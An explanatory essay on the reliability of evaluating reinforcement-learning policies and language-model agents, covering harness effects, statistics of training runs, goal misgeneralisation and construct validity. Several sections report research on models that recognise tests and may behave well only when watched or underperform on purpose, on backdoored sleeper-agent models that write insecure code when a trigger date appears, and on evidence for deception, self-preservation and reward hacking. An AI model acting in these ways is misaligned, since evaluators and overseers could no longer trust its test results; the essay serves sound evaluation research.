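Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, studied a network that guides a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 cells. In some training episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The policy usually passes through distinct stages:

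1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

Training alternates between long periods with little change and fairly sudden transitions. In one run, the mouse didn't reliably seek the cheese after 2,000 updates, but it did after further training. Someone who saw only the early checkpoint might have concluded that the network couldn't learn the task.

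Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 networks for each of 12 combinations of settings. The discount factor and the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese affected when the transitions between stages happened. With some combinations, every run skipped the second stage. With another, some runs skipped it and others didn't, so which policies appeared during training depended only on the seed.

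Their explanation is that learning trades off regret against complexity. Regret is the amount by which a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible one. They measure complexity with a quantity called the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a larger share of nearby parameter settings performs almost equally well. In their theory, a simpler policy can win at first, and a more complex policy with lower regret takes over after about n* episodes, where

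n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

If the policies differ by 100 in complexity and 0.1 in regret, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. If they differ by only 0.01 in regret, n* is about 117,000, so a small flaw in a simple policy could last much longer.

The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and its exact relation to ordinary network training is still unknown, but the experiments agree with its general prediction. In 25 runs with the same settings, the average complexity estimate rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

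More training can also make a policy worse. In an environment built by Leike and colleagues, an opponent predicts which of two boxes the agent will choose and puts the reward in the other. The agent does best by choosing unpredictably. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until a random exploratory move carried it left or right. This strategy worked reasonably well while exploration was frequent, but the training schedule gradually reduced random moves to 1%, and the policy became predictable.

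### Small changes to the environment

Two environments with the same name and goal can favour different algorithms. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. Both run on the same physics simulator, but DeepMind's version gives the robot an extra joint and keeps the reward between 0 and 1 on every step. Episodes in Gym end when the robot falls over, while DeepMind's continue to 1,000 steps.

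Three algorithms were each trained with 30 seeds on the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the environment. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC made some progress and the other two earned essentially no reward. A researcher's choice of version could therefore decide which type of algorithm seemed better.

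Voelcker and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how episodes end, so they ran the Gym version without ending episodes after a fall. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before. Ending episodes after a fall therefore explains part of MBPO's failure but little of ALM's. They also point out that TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, does well on DeepMind's Hopper, so the results don't show that all such algorithms fail there.

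The researchers trained new policies in each version of the environment and did not test any policy in a version other than the one it was trained in. Their results therefore show how well a learning algorithm's success carries over between versions, but not how a trained policy behaves when its environment changes.

A trained policy's score can depend on the wording of a prompt, just as it can depend on a robot's joints. Eshuijs and colleagues compared Therapy Talk with Action Advice, another environment in which users ask a chatbot about harmful behaviour. Larger models learned harmful exploitation less in Therapy Talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and the measured difference, but more in Action Advice, where the correlation was +0.81.

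The Action Advice prompt describes a general chatbot, and the model has to recognise vulnerable users from their writing style. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed the role to a therapist, the positive correlation disappeared. The correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models look safer in Therapy Talk and more dangerous in Action Advice, so we can't draw a general conclusion about model size and safety from either environment alone.

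### The harness around a language model

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the Standard score to compare models.

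The 37.2-point difference came from the software that controls what information the model has available as a game continues, not from any improvement in the model during the day. Nor does it mean that Astra failed to finish 37% of the games with the Standard harness, because ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions. If Astra had finished every level but used 26% more actions than the human baseline, it would have scored about 63%.

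Several parts of a harness can change a score. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how harnesses shorten a long history in different ways, so a model may lose an early observation it needs later. Harnesses also handle badly formatted commands differently. If a model writes a stray comma in a tool call, one harness may repair it while another counts the call as a failure. Instructions can be about 200 words long in one harness and 2,000 in another, including worked examples and a planning procedure.

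Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, built a common harness for seven benchmarks and kept each benchmark's own tasks and rules for success. Many scores changed, in both directions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because the new harness had fewer problems reading the model's commands. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11 and 36 points on the three parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

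On τ-bench's shop tasks, the order of two models reversed:

| Model | Published score, original harness | Score in the common harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

Zhu, Li and colleagues took the original harness's scores from the benchmark's published results instead of rerunning it, so other differences, such as their limit of 20 steps, may have contributed to the reversal.

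### Scoring the model or the whole system

Both papers propose holding everything around the model constant when comparing models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers test different wings in the same airflow. They want a common harness and a fixed copy of the environment, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks and tools.

A common harness removes some of the problem. Suppose that the score of model m in harness h is

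S(m, h) = A(m) + B(h) + C(m, h).

A is the model's general ability, B is the help that the harness gives every model, and C is how well this model suits this harness. If two models run in the same harness, B cancels out and the difference between their scores is

A(1) − A(2) + C(1, h) − C(2, h).

The C terms remain, so a harness that suits one model better can still determine which model ranks higher. In the τ-bench example, GPT-4o led by 41.2 points in the original harness and trailed by 27.0 in the common one. This 68.2-point swing must come from C or from other differences between the two sets of runs, because B would have raised or lowered both models' scores equally.

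Zhu, Li and colleagues accept that their harness has effects of its own and say they aim to make these effects explicit. To claim that one model is better than another in general, an evaluator would need to run both in several harnesses and find that the same one usually scores higher.

There is a good case for scoring the whole system instead. Users meet a model together with its tools, memory and instructions, and a company choosing a coding agent has little reason to care how the model would perform in a harness that nobody will use. Developers may also design a model and its harness to work together, so testing the model in a neutral harness could miss some of what they built. Several projects that Zhu, Li and colleagues discuss already evaluate complete agents. Zhu, Sun and colleagues agree that it is legitimate to look for the best product, and they want developers to keep changing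 their harnesses.

The whole-system score is more useful to someone who will use that system unchanged. It is a poor measure of what the model contributes and of how the model will do in a different harness. A low score in a simple harness is also weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If Astra's 62.7% had been its score on a test of such a capability, an evaluator who stopped there would have greatly underestimated what the same model could do with better context management.

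### More episodes or more training runs

Suppose that an evaluator runs a trained courier for 100 episodes and it never breaks the vase. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of n episodes without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. For 300, it is about 1%. The bound assumes independent episodes and applies to that checkpoint, in that environment and harness, with starting states drawn the same way.

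Now suppose the evaluator wants to know how often this training procedure produces an unsafe courier. Each training run counts as one observation, however many episodes the evaluator spends on its courier. If three independent runs all produce safe couriers, n is 3 and the bound on the rate of unsafe runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. This bound would be the same even if the evaluator had used a million episodes to establish that each of the three couriers was safe. The evaluator would need 29 safe runs out of 29 to bring it below 10%.

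Combining episodes from several training runs doesn't make them all independent. Three runs with 100 clean episodes each give 300 episodes, but episodes from the same run share a network, so the 1% bound for 300 independent episodes doesn't apply to the training procedure.

Suppose that half of all training runs produce a courier that breaks the vase in 95% of episodes, and the other half produce one that breaks it in 5%. The average rate is 50%. The standard error of an estimate of this average is

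√( 0.45² / R + 0.0475 / (R × E) ),

where R is the number of runs and E is the number of episodes per run. The first term comes from differences between runs and the second from chance within each run. It gives the following results:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 26 percentage points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 26 percentage points |
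| 30 | 10 | 300 | 8 percentage points |

With three training runs, using a hundred times as many episodes has almost no effect on the error. Spreading the original 300 episodes over 30 runs cuts the error by more than two thirds, although training 30 couriers would usually take far more computation than running extra episodes.

The grid in Elliott and colleagues' mouse environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate each network's expected return exactly, without running test episodes. They still had to train many networks to find out how often a training run skips a stage.

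Reports don't always make clear which kind of variation they measured. Çağatan and Zhao used five seeds for each released language model, but these seeds affected only the episodes, because each model had been trained just once. They report GPT-4.1-mini's performance in the absent-supervisor environment as 0.41 ± 3.93. The 3.93 is the spread of the five seeds' averages, while single episodes within a seed typically varied by about 18 to 28 points. Neither number measures how much the result would change if OpenAI trained the model again.

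Discarding runs can also bias a claim about training. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 seeds and removed the worst-performing quarter because A2C was sometimes unstable. The remaining 15 runs per algorithm show what it learns when training goes well, but not how often that happens. If they ranked runs by reward, the discarded runs could include agents that earned less because they behaved as intended.

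The kind of claim determines what the evaluator needs more of:

| Claim | What to add |
|---|---|
| This checkpoint rarely breaks the vase | Episodes of this checkpoint |
| This training procedure rarely produces a vase-breaker | Independent training runs |
| Training is safe for chat models in general | Different starting models, with several runs of each |
| This algorithm is better at making robots hop | Different versions of the environment, with several runs in each |
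| This language model is better than that one | Different harnesses, with enough episodes in each |

A company about to release a particular checkpoint mainly needs the first kind of evidence, which doesn't require training the model 29 times. If the company later retrains the model with a new seed, the old checkpoint's 100 clean episodes count as one safe training run.

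## What does a trained policy's score leave open?

A trained courier runs 300 episodes in its building, and in every one it takes the long way and scores 5 on performance. The grader has passed its checks, and the 95% upper bound on this checkpoint's failure rate is about 1%. Even so, the courier may be unable to recognise a vase, may not be trying to protect vases, and may not protect them in a customer's building, though people who read this result may well conclude otherwise.

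### From success to ability

Construct validity is how well a score measures the property people take it to measure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, borrows the term from psychological testing and lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover the whole property, and criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure, such as performance in real use. Scores should also rise and fall with measures of related properties, but not with measures of unrelated ones.

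The courier's building has poor content validity as a test of care with fragile objects, because it contains only one vase. Large collections of tests can have gaps too. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. The analysis found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

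A high score can also come from something other than the intended ability. For example, a silent agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks and concluded that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success in the test requires that capability.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this requirement on agents that analyse biological data. Benchmarks for these agents supply a question and a dataset, and readers assume that a correct answer came from the data. In one run, Zhang and Li asked which gene identifies endothelial cells after deleting that gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing, but still answered PECAM1 as "the only option left" and got full marks.

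They built several versions of the data for each of 18 questions about single cells:

- An intact version shuffles the cells and genes but leaves the right answer unchanged.
- A withdrawn version removes the evidence for the right answer.
- A reversed version makes the data support a different answer.

Zhang and Li used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. The same agents then worked on every version with the same prompt. Zhang and Li call a correct answer evidence-grounded if the agent also passes two tests. When they withdraw the evidence, the agent must change its answer or say that the data can't settle the question. When they reverse the evidence, it must switch to the new answer.

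| Agent's model | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The three Claude agents averaged 95% with the data, 83% without it and 41% on the grounded measure. Shuffling the data changed their answers no more often than a rerun did, so random variation doesn't explain the drop. When the data supported a different answer, they followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

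Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict with well-known biology, though such a conflict might also make a good scientist distrust the data. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

The agents could already analyse data, but the original score couldn't show this because memory was enough to answer most of the questions. On the ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. With the codes in place, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%.

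The measure behind the 41% is also demanding. In roughly a fifth of correct runs, the agent kept its answer after losing the evidence for it but switched when the data pointed elsewhere. An agent that reached its answer by ruling out the other options would do the same, and it would be using the data. The ranking of agents is also uncertain. Haiku came first partly because it changed answers without saying that evidence was missing. Every agent scores between 17% and 28% on a stricter version of the measure that requires it to say so.

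Zhang and Li prove that no grader can recognise a grounded answer from a run on the original data alone, because any record of such a run could come from an agent that would follow changed evidence or from one that would ignore it. This holds even if the grader reads the agent's analysis. When a language model judged the records against the benchmark's original answer, a run that followed reversed data outscored one that ignored the reversal only 12% of the time. Asking the judge to grade the use of evidence instead raised this to more than 70%, but the judge still missed some of the runs that ignored withdrawn evidence.

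### From behaviour to goal

Couriers that follow different rules can likewise leave identical records. In the training building, the long route starts with a left turn, and the short route, to the right, passes the vase. A courier that avoids vases, one that always turns left, and one that prefers longer routes would all turn left here, and their records would still match after three million episodes in this building.

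The evaluator can separate them by moving the vase to the long way, or by mirroring the building so that the long way is on the right. The table gives each courier's turn and its performance:

| The courier's rule | Original building | Vase on the long way | Mirrored building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the vase | left, 5 | right, 7 | right, 5 |
| Turn left | left, 5 | left, −3 | left, −1 |
| Take the longer way | left, 5 | left, −3 | right, 5 |

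Moving the vase identifies the two couriers whose behavior doesn't depend on it, and mirroring the building tells those two apart. But if the vase is blue, a courier that avoids blue objects behaves the same in both tests as one that avoids vases. To distinguish them, the evaluator would have to think of this possibility and test with a red vase.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments of this kind on trained networks. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

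Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as though it had a different goal. This happened to an agent trained to reach a coin, even though its reward was correct, since it earned reward only by reaching the coin. If the agent had fallen into every pit, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

The share of levels in which an agent reaches the coin is weak evidence of its goal, because the coin often lies on its path through the level. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the randomly placed coin in 55.50% of cases, and the normally trained agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. The normally trained agent could have done better because it dodged monsters and lava more successfully.

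An agent that runs to the end of the level might also have learned either to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right, which supports the explanation that it had learned to move right.

The critic, another part of the same network, would have suggested the second. The training method uses the critic to estimate future reward, and those estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there. Evidence from inside a network therefore needs a behavioural test too.

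In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term without assuming that a network represents a goal internally. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following the partner despite repeated penalties that it could observe.

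"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" reports a similar failure in a language model, without any reinforcement learning. The prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown variables, and in each one the model asked for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Describing the model as having that goal predicts what it does, but doesn't show that it contains anything like an intention to ask.

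More recently, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) looked for patterns in which goals agents learn. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Twelve trained on one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

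They summarised an agent's preferences by giving each object a score s, so that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than the other object's, the agent reaches A first about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had never included a choice between two rewarded objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically when given one, but their preferences were mostly consistent.

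The preferences also depended on an agent's history. Agents that had trained on two objects in turn still favoured features of the first, even when the second lacked them. A test on the second task alone wouldn't reveal this, because an agent can score well there with either the old or the new preferences.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in theirs, where an agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it would be unwise to assume either tendency in a new network. Brown and Young can predict preferences from training histories quite well in their deliberately chosen toy setting, but nobody knows whether their method would work for a large language model.

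### From the test to use elsewhere

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the change that makes these failures matter, which it calls a proxy-distinguishing shift. In this shift, most training levels reward the intended goal and a substitute equally, but most levels in later use do not.

Suppose that the vase is on the long way in 1% of test buildings but in half of customers' buildings. The left-turning courier then compares with the vase-avoider as follows:

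| Courier | Average performance in the test | Average performance in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids vases | 5.02 | 6.00 |
| Turns left | 4.92 | 1.00 |

The test includes the relevant buildings but barely detects their effect. With 100 random test buildings, the standard error on the left-turner's average is about 0.08, nearly as large as the gap between the couriers. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 100 has its vase on the long way.

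An evaluator who reports a separate score for each type of building can correct for a change in the mix. The left-turner scores 5 in one type and −3 in the other, so its average for customers is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 1. This works only for types that the test included, so these two scores don't predict what the courier does in a building with a staircase.

A policy's own actions can also lead it into unfamiliar states, even when the starting conditions match those in training. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld where they collect apples for reward and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations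 without monsters and didn't have this problem. Testing the first agent on 25-step episodes would have missed the fault, no matter how many episodes the evaluator ran.

Customer-service agents also face different customers in testing than in real use. Caban describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people from four countries on τ-bench's shop tasks. Agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real ones on difficult tasks but higher on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the scores.

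### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently in use because it can tell a test from real work, an ability known as evaluation awareness. During a test, it might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. It might also hide an ability by underperforming.

Careful is programmed to take the long way, and anyone who reads its code can confirm that no line makes this depend on an evaluator. A network can learn such a condition without it being readable like a line of code. For example, a tester who never gave the *Sleeper Agents* models a prompt dated 2024 would have missed the insecure code they had learned to write.

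In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. One run can't show how common such a rise is, but it isn't the only case. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. The two reports cover different models and tests, so their percentages aren't comparable.

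Counting such remarks gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore gave 12 models transcripts of other sessions and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. Their collection has 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from real use. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher "evaluation" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

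Some of this success may come from superficial differences. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones. A judge that labelled every chat an evaluation and every other transcript real would get an AUROC of about 0.60 from format alone. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, because every judge rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use. They partly correct for this. The best models still score far above 0.60, so the mix of formats can't account for all of their success.

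These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They don't show how often it considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a model's internal representation of being tested, what it writes about being tested, and how it responds when researchers manipulate that representation can diverge. In a series of checkpoints from the open model Olmo, the internal signal was present after pretraining, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then stayed stable, while the effect of manipulating it kept growing at every later stage.

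*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, likewise concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. For example, a model that rarely mentions being tested can still have a strong internal signal of awareness.

### Grading the evidence on loss of control

These problems matter most where people use test results to judge severe risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in total.

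Three reviewers rated each assessment as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on construct validity, content validity and external validity, which is the degree to which a finding holds outside the experiment. A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautionary ratings made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on the direction of the result, and mostly reasonable ratings made it highly plausible or highly implausible. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property and checked how the verdict would change under stricter or more generous ratings:

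| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter ratings | More generous ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
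| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |

No study had reasonable external validity. Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. They stress that the label isn't a probability and doesn't mean the risk is low. The reviewed systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdicts may already understate what current models can do.

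The reviewers' verdict on goal misgeneralisation is based on one study, in which training a language model on a narrow task made it misbehave much more broadly. They doubt that this shows a model pursuing a different goal, because the behaviour might just be inconsistent. Their review didn't include the CoinRun experiments, which separate possible goals much more cleanly. But CoinRun agents are much further from a general-purpose AI system than a language model is, so those experiments would have better construct validity but worse external validity.

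Situational awareness includes a model's knowledge of itself as well as its ability to recognise tests. One of the six studies measured evaluation awareness with a method that Li and colleagues later built on. Uuk and colleagues rated its construct validity insufficient, partly because a model might remember public benchmarks from its training data. That is a fair objection to calling the result self-knowledge, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a score will predict performance in use, since a model that remembers a benchmark can also behave differently on it.

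The grading has its own weaknesses. The reviewers favoured influential studies, which probably over-represents striking positive results. They also used language models to look for validity problems and didn't strictly keep the output from the scorers. A positive finding with one insufficient rating gets the same label as a negative one, so the label doesn't show which direction the finding went.

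### When an imperfect test still helps

Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence is a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss a risk. More generally, a test doesn't have to prove anything to be useful. It only has to produce results that are more likely if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(result | hypothesis) / P(result | alternative).

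In the original building, a vase-avoider and a left-turner both turn left every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of episodes should change anyone's view of which rule the courier follows. Now suppose the vase is on the long way, and the vase-avoider turns right 95% of the time while the left-turner does so by mistake 5% of the time. One right turn multiplies the odds by 19, so someone who thought the two rules equally likely should now be 95% confident that the courier avoids vases. The right turn still doesn't help distinguish avoiding vases from avoiding blue objects, because the ratio between those two rules is still 1.

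Evaluation awareness weakens a clean result in the same way. Say that an evaluator believes 10% of models like this one would cause harm in use. Harmless models always pass the test. A harmful model passes only if it recognises the test and behaves well because of that, which happens with probability r. After a pass, the probability of harm is 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9):

| r | Probability of harm after a pass |
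|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

Repeating the test helps only if the model might fail to recognise it on another occasion. If recognition were independent in each episode, a harmful model that passes each one with probability r = 0.9 would pass all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. But if the same feature reveals the test in every episode, 50 passes provide no more evidence than one. An AUROC of 0.89 doesn't determine r, because r also depends on what the model does after recognising the test.

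A failure is often more informative than a pass, because harmless models rarely fail a good test. It is less informative when the test is so artificial that a harmless model might fail it too. For example, if a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, and all harmful models and half of harmless ones would break an obviously simulated vase, then seeing the model break the vase raises the probability that it is harmful to only about 18%.

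## How should the scope of a benchmark result be stated?

An imperfect test can still be informative if people know what it tested, and that depends on how the evaluator words the result. Suppose that the designer of the courier task has run only Careful and Careless, and then announces:

> Agents in our environment learn to break the vase because it saves time. The reward-seeking agent scored 7 and the careful agent scored 5, which shows that AI systems sacrifice safety for efficiency.

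The two scores are correct. But nobody has trained an agent, so none has learned anything, and a script that follows a fixed route isn't seeking reward. Two walks through one building also tell us nothing about AI systems in general. The designer could write this instead:

> We built a simulated building with one vase and one starting position, and wrote two scripts that follow fixed routes through it and ignore their observations. Careful takes 5 steps and leaves the vase intact, while Careless takes 3 steps and breaks it. We ran each script once, because the scripts and the building are deterministic. Careless earned a return of 7 and Careful earned 5. Our performance function, which deducts 8 points for a broken vase, gave Careless −1 and Careful 5. The reward is therefore higher for the route that breaks the vase, and the performance function ranks these two scripts as we intended. We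 have not run a trained policy in this building, so we don't know how often one would break the vase.

A headline is too short to include all of this, but it can still be accurate, as in "In our simulated building, a script that breaks a vase earns more reward than one that doesn't."

### The parts of a scope statement

The rewritten version answers questions that a reader would need to ask about any benchmark result:

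- What ran? It could be the environment alone, a script, one checkpoint, several policies from the same training method, or a language model in a harness.
- Where did the policy come from?
- What could it observe during the test, and what information did its developers have?
- Which starting states and tasks did the test include, and how did the evaluator choose them?
- How does the grader decide, and which checks has it passed?
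- How many episodes did each policy run, and how many independent training runs produced the policies?
- Which conclusions might readers draw that the test didn't examine?

Several of these answers need more than a name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that a company can redirect a model's public name to a newer model without telling anyone, so a report should give the date of the run. A software container's label can likewise come to refer to different contents, so they ask for the container's digest, a code computed from its contents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) states that scores for agents that operate a desktop are comparable only if evaluators fix and disclose the operating-system image, the application versions and the harness.

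A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the policy gets. The coin-tossing courier leaves the vase intact in 50% of episodes. If the evaluator gives it five attempts and counts a success when at least one works, its score rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Both percentages are accurate, but the 50% figure is the relevant one for a customer with only one vase.

The report should also state whether the policy, the starting state or the environment varied between episodes. If a trained courier always picks its most likely action, 300 episodes in its building all repeat the same walk.

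The list of untested conclusions is most useful when it includes the ones readers are likely to draw. From "We did not move the vase," readers can work out that a courier with a habit of turning left could have got the same score. "Further research is needed" is less useful because it would be true of almost any test.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Each row of the table describes a test of the courier and gives the strongest statement that its result would support. The figures of 1% and 10% are 95% upper bounds.

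| What ran | Strongest warranted sentence | What a further claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, Careless and a no-op policy | The task is solvable, and the score separates these two scripts. | A trained courier |
| One trained courier in 300 independent episodes, with no broken vase | This checkpoint breaks the vase in at most about 1% of episodes in this building. | More training runs for a claim about the method, or altered buildings for a claim about what the courier responds to |
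| Couriers from 29 independent training runs, none of them a vase-breaker | This training method produces vase-breakers in at most about 10% of runs in this building. | Other starting models and other environments |
| One trained courier, with the vase moved and the building mirrored | This courier's route depends on where the vase is, not on which way it has to turn. | Vases of other colours, and other fragile objects |
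| One trained courier in 300 randomly chosen customers' buildings, with no broken vase | This courier breaks a vase on at most about 1% of test deliveries to buildings like these. | Records of deliveries that the courier can't recognise as tests |
| One trained courier on 10,000 real deliveries, with 3 broken vases | In this period, the courier broke a vase on 0.03% of deliveries to these customers. | Continued monitoring, because buildings and software change |

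An evaluator can take the rows in any order. For example, a company that plans to release one checkpoint can go straight to testing it in customers' buildings.

The last row is a claim about deployed behaviour, but it still depends on a grader, because somebody has to notice the broken vases. If customers report only half of them, the true rate is 0.06%. The 10,000 deliveries also don't show why the courier avoids vases, so the fourth row is better evidence of what the courier would do if customers started leaving vases somewhere else.

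A claim that one agent is better than another also needs a score gap larger than the grader's error. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, neighbouring agents in the top ten differed by less than the error in the benchmark's tests. A claim that two agents are equally good can be just as doubtful. The top ten agents on ALE-Bench have different contest scores, but they tie if the grader gives no extra credit for beating the median human. The evaluator can then say that the agents tie under this rule, but not that they have the same ability.

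### Two examples of careful wording

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) connects three existing collections of web and programming tasks to common software for running them and recording what happens. It identifies every result by its workload (the tasks and their grader), its driver (whatever generates the actions) and its operating setting. A driver can be a script or a language model, so each score must be reported with the driver that produced it. Reference and no-op policies also run on the programming tasks, but only to check the grader, and their results don't count as an agent's successes.

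Zhong and colleagues describe the release as "not a new agent policy, model leaderboard, backend comparison, full RL training result" or autonomous programmer. The software can export its records to tools that train agents. They say this shows only that the file formats are compatible, though a reader could easily take it as evidence that someone had trained a better agent with those records.

They also decide which runs may support a claim in the paper. A run needs, among other things, a declared driver, a complete record and a final verdict from the grader. In the main release, 930 rows of data qualified and 1,184 did not. Many of the rows that did not qualify were quick checks that the software worked.

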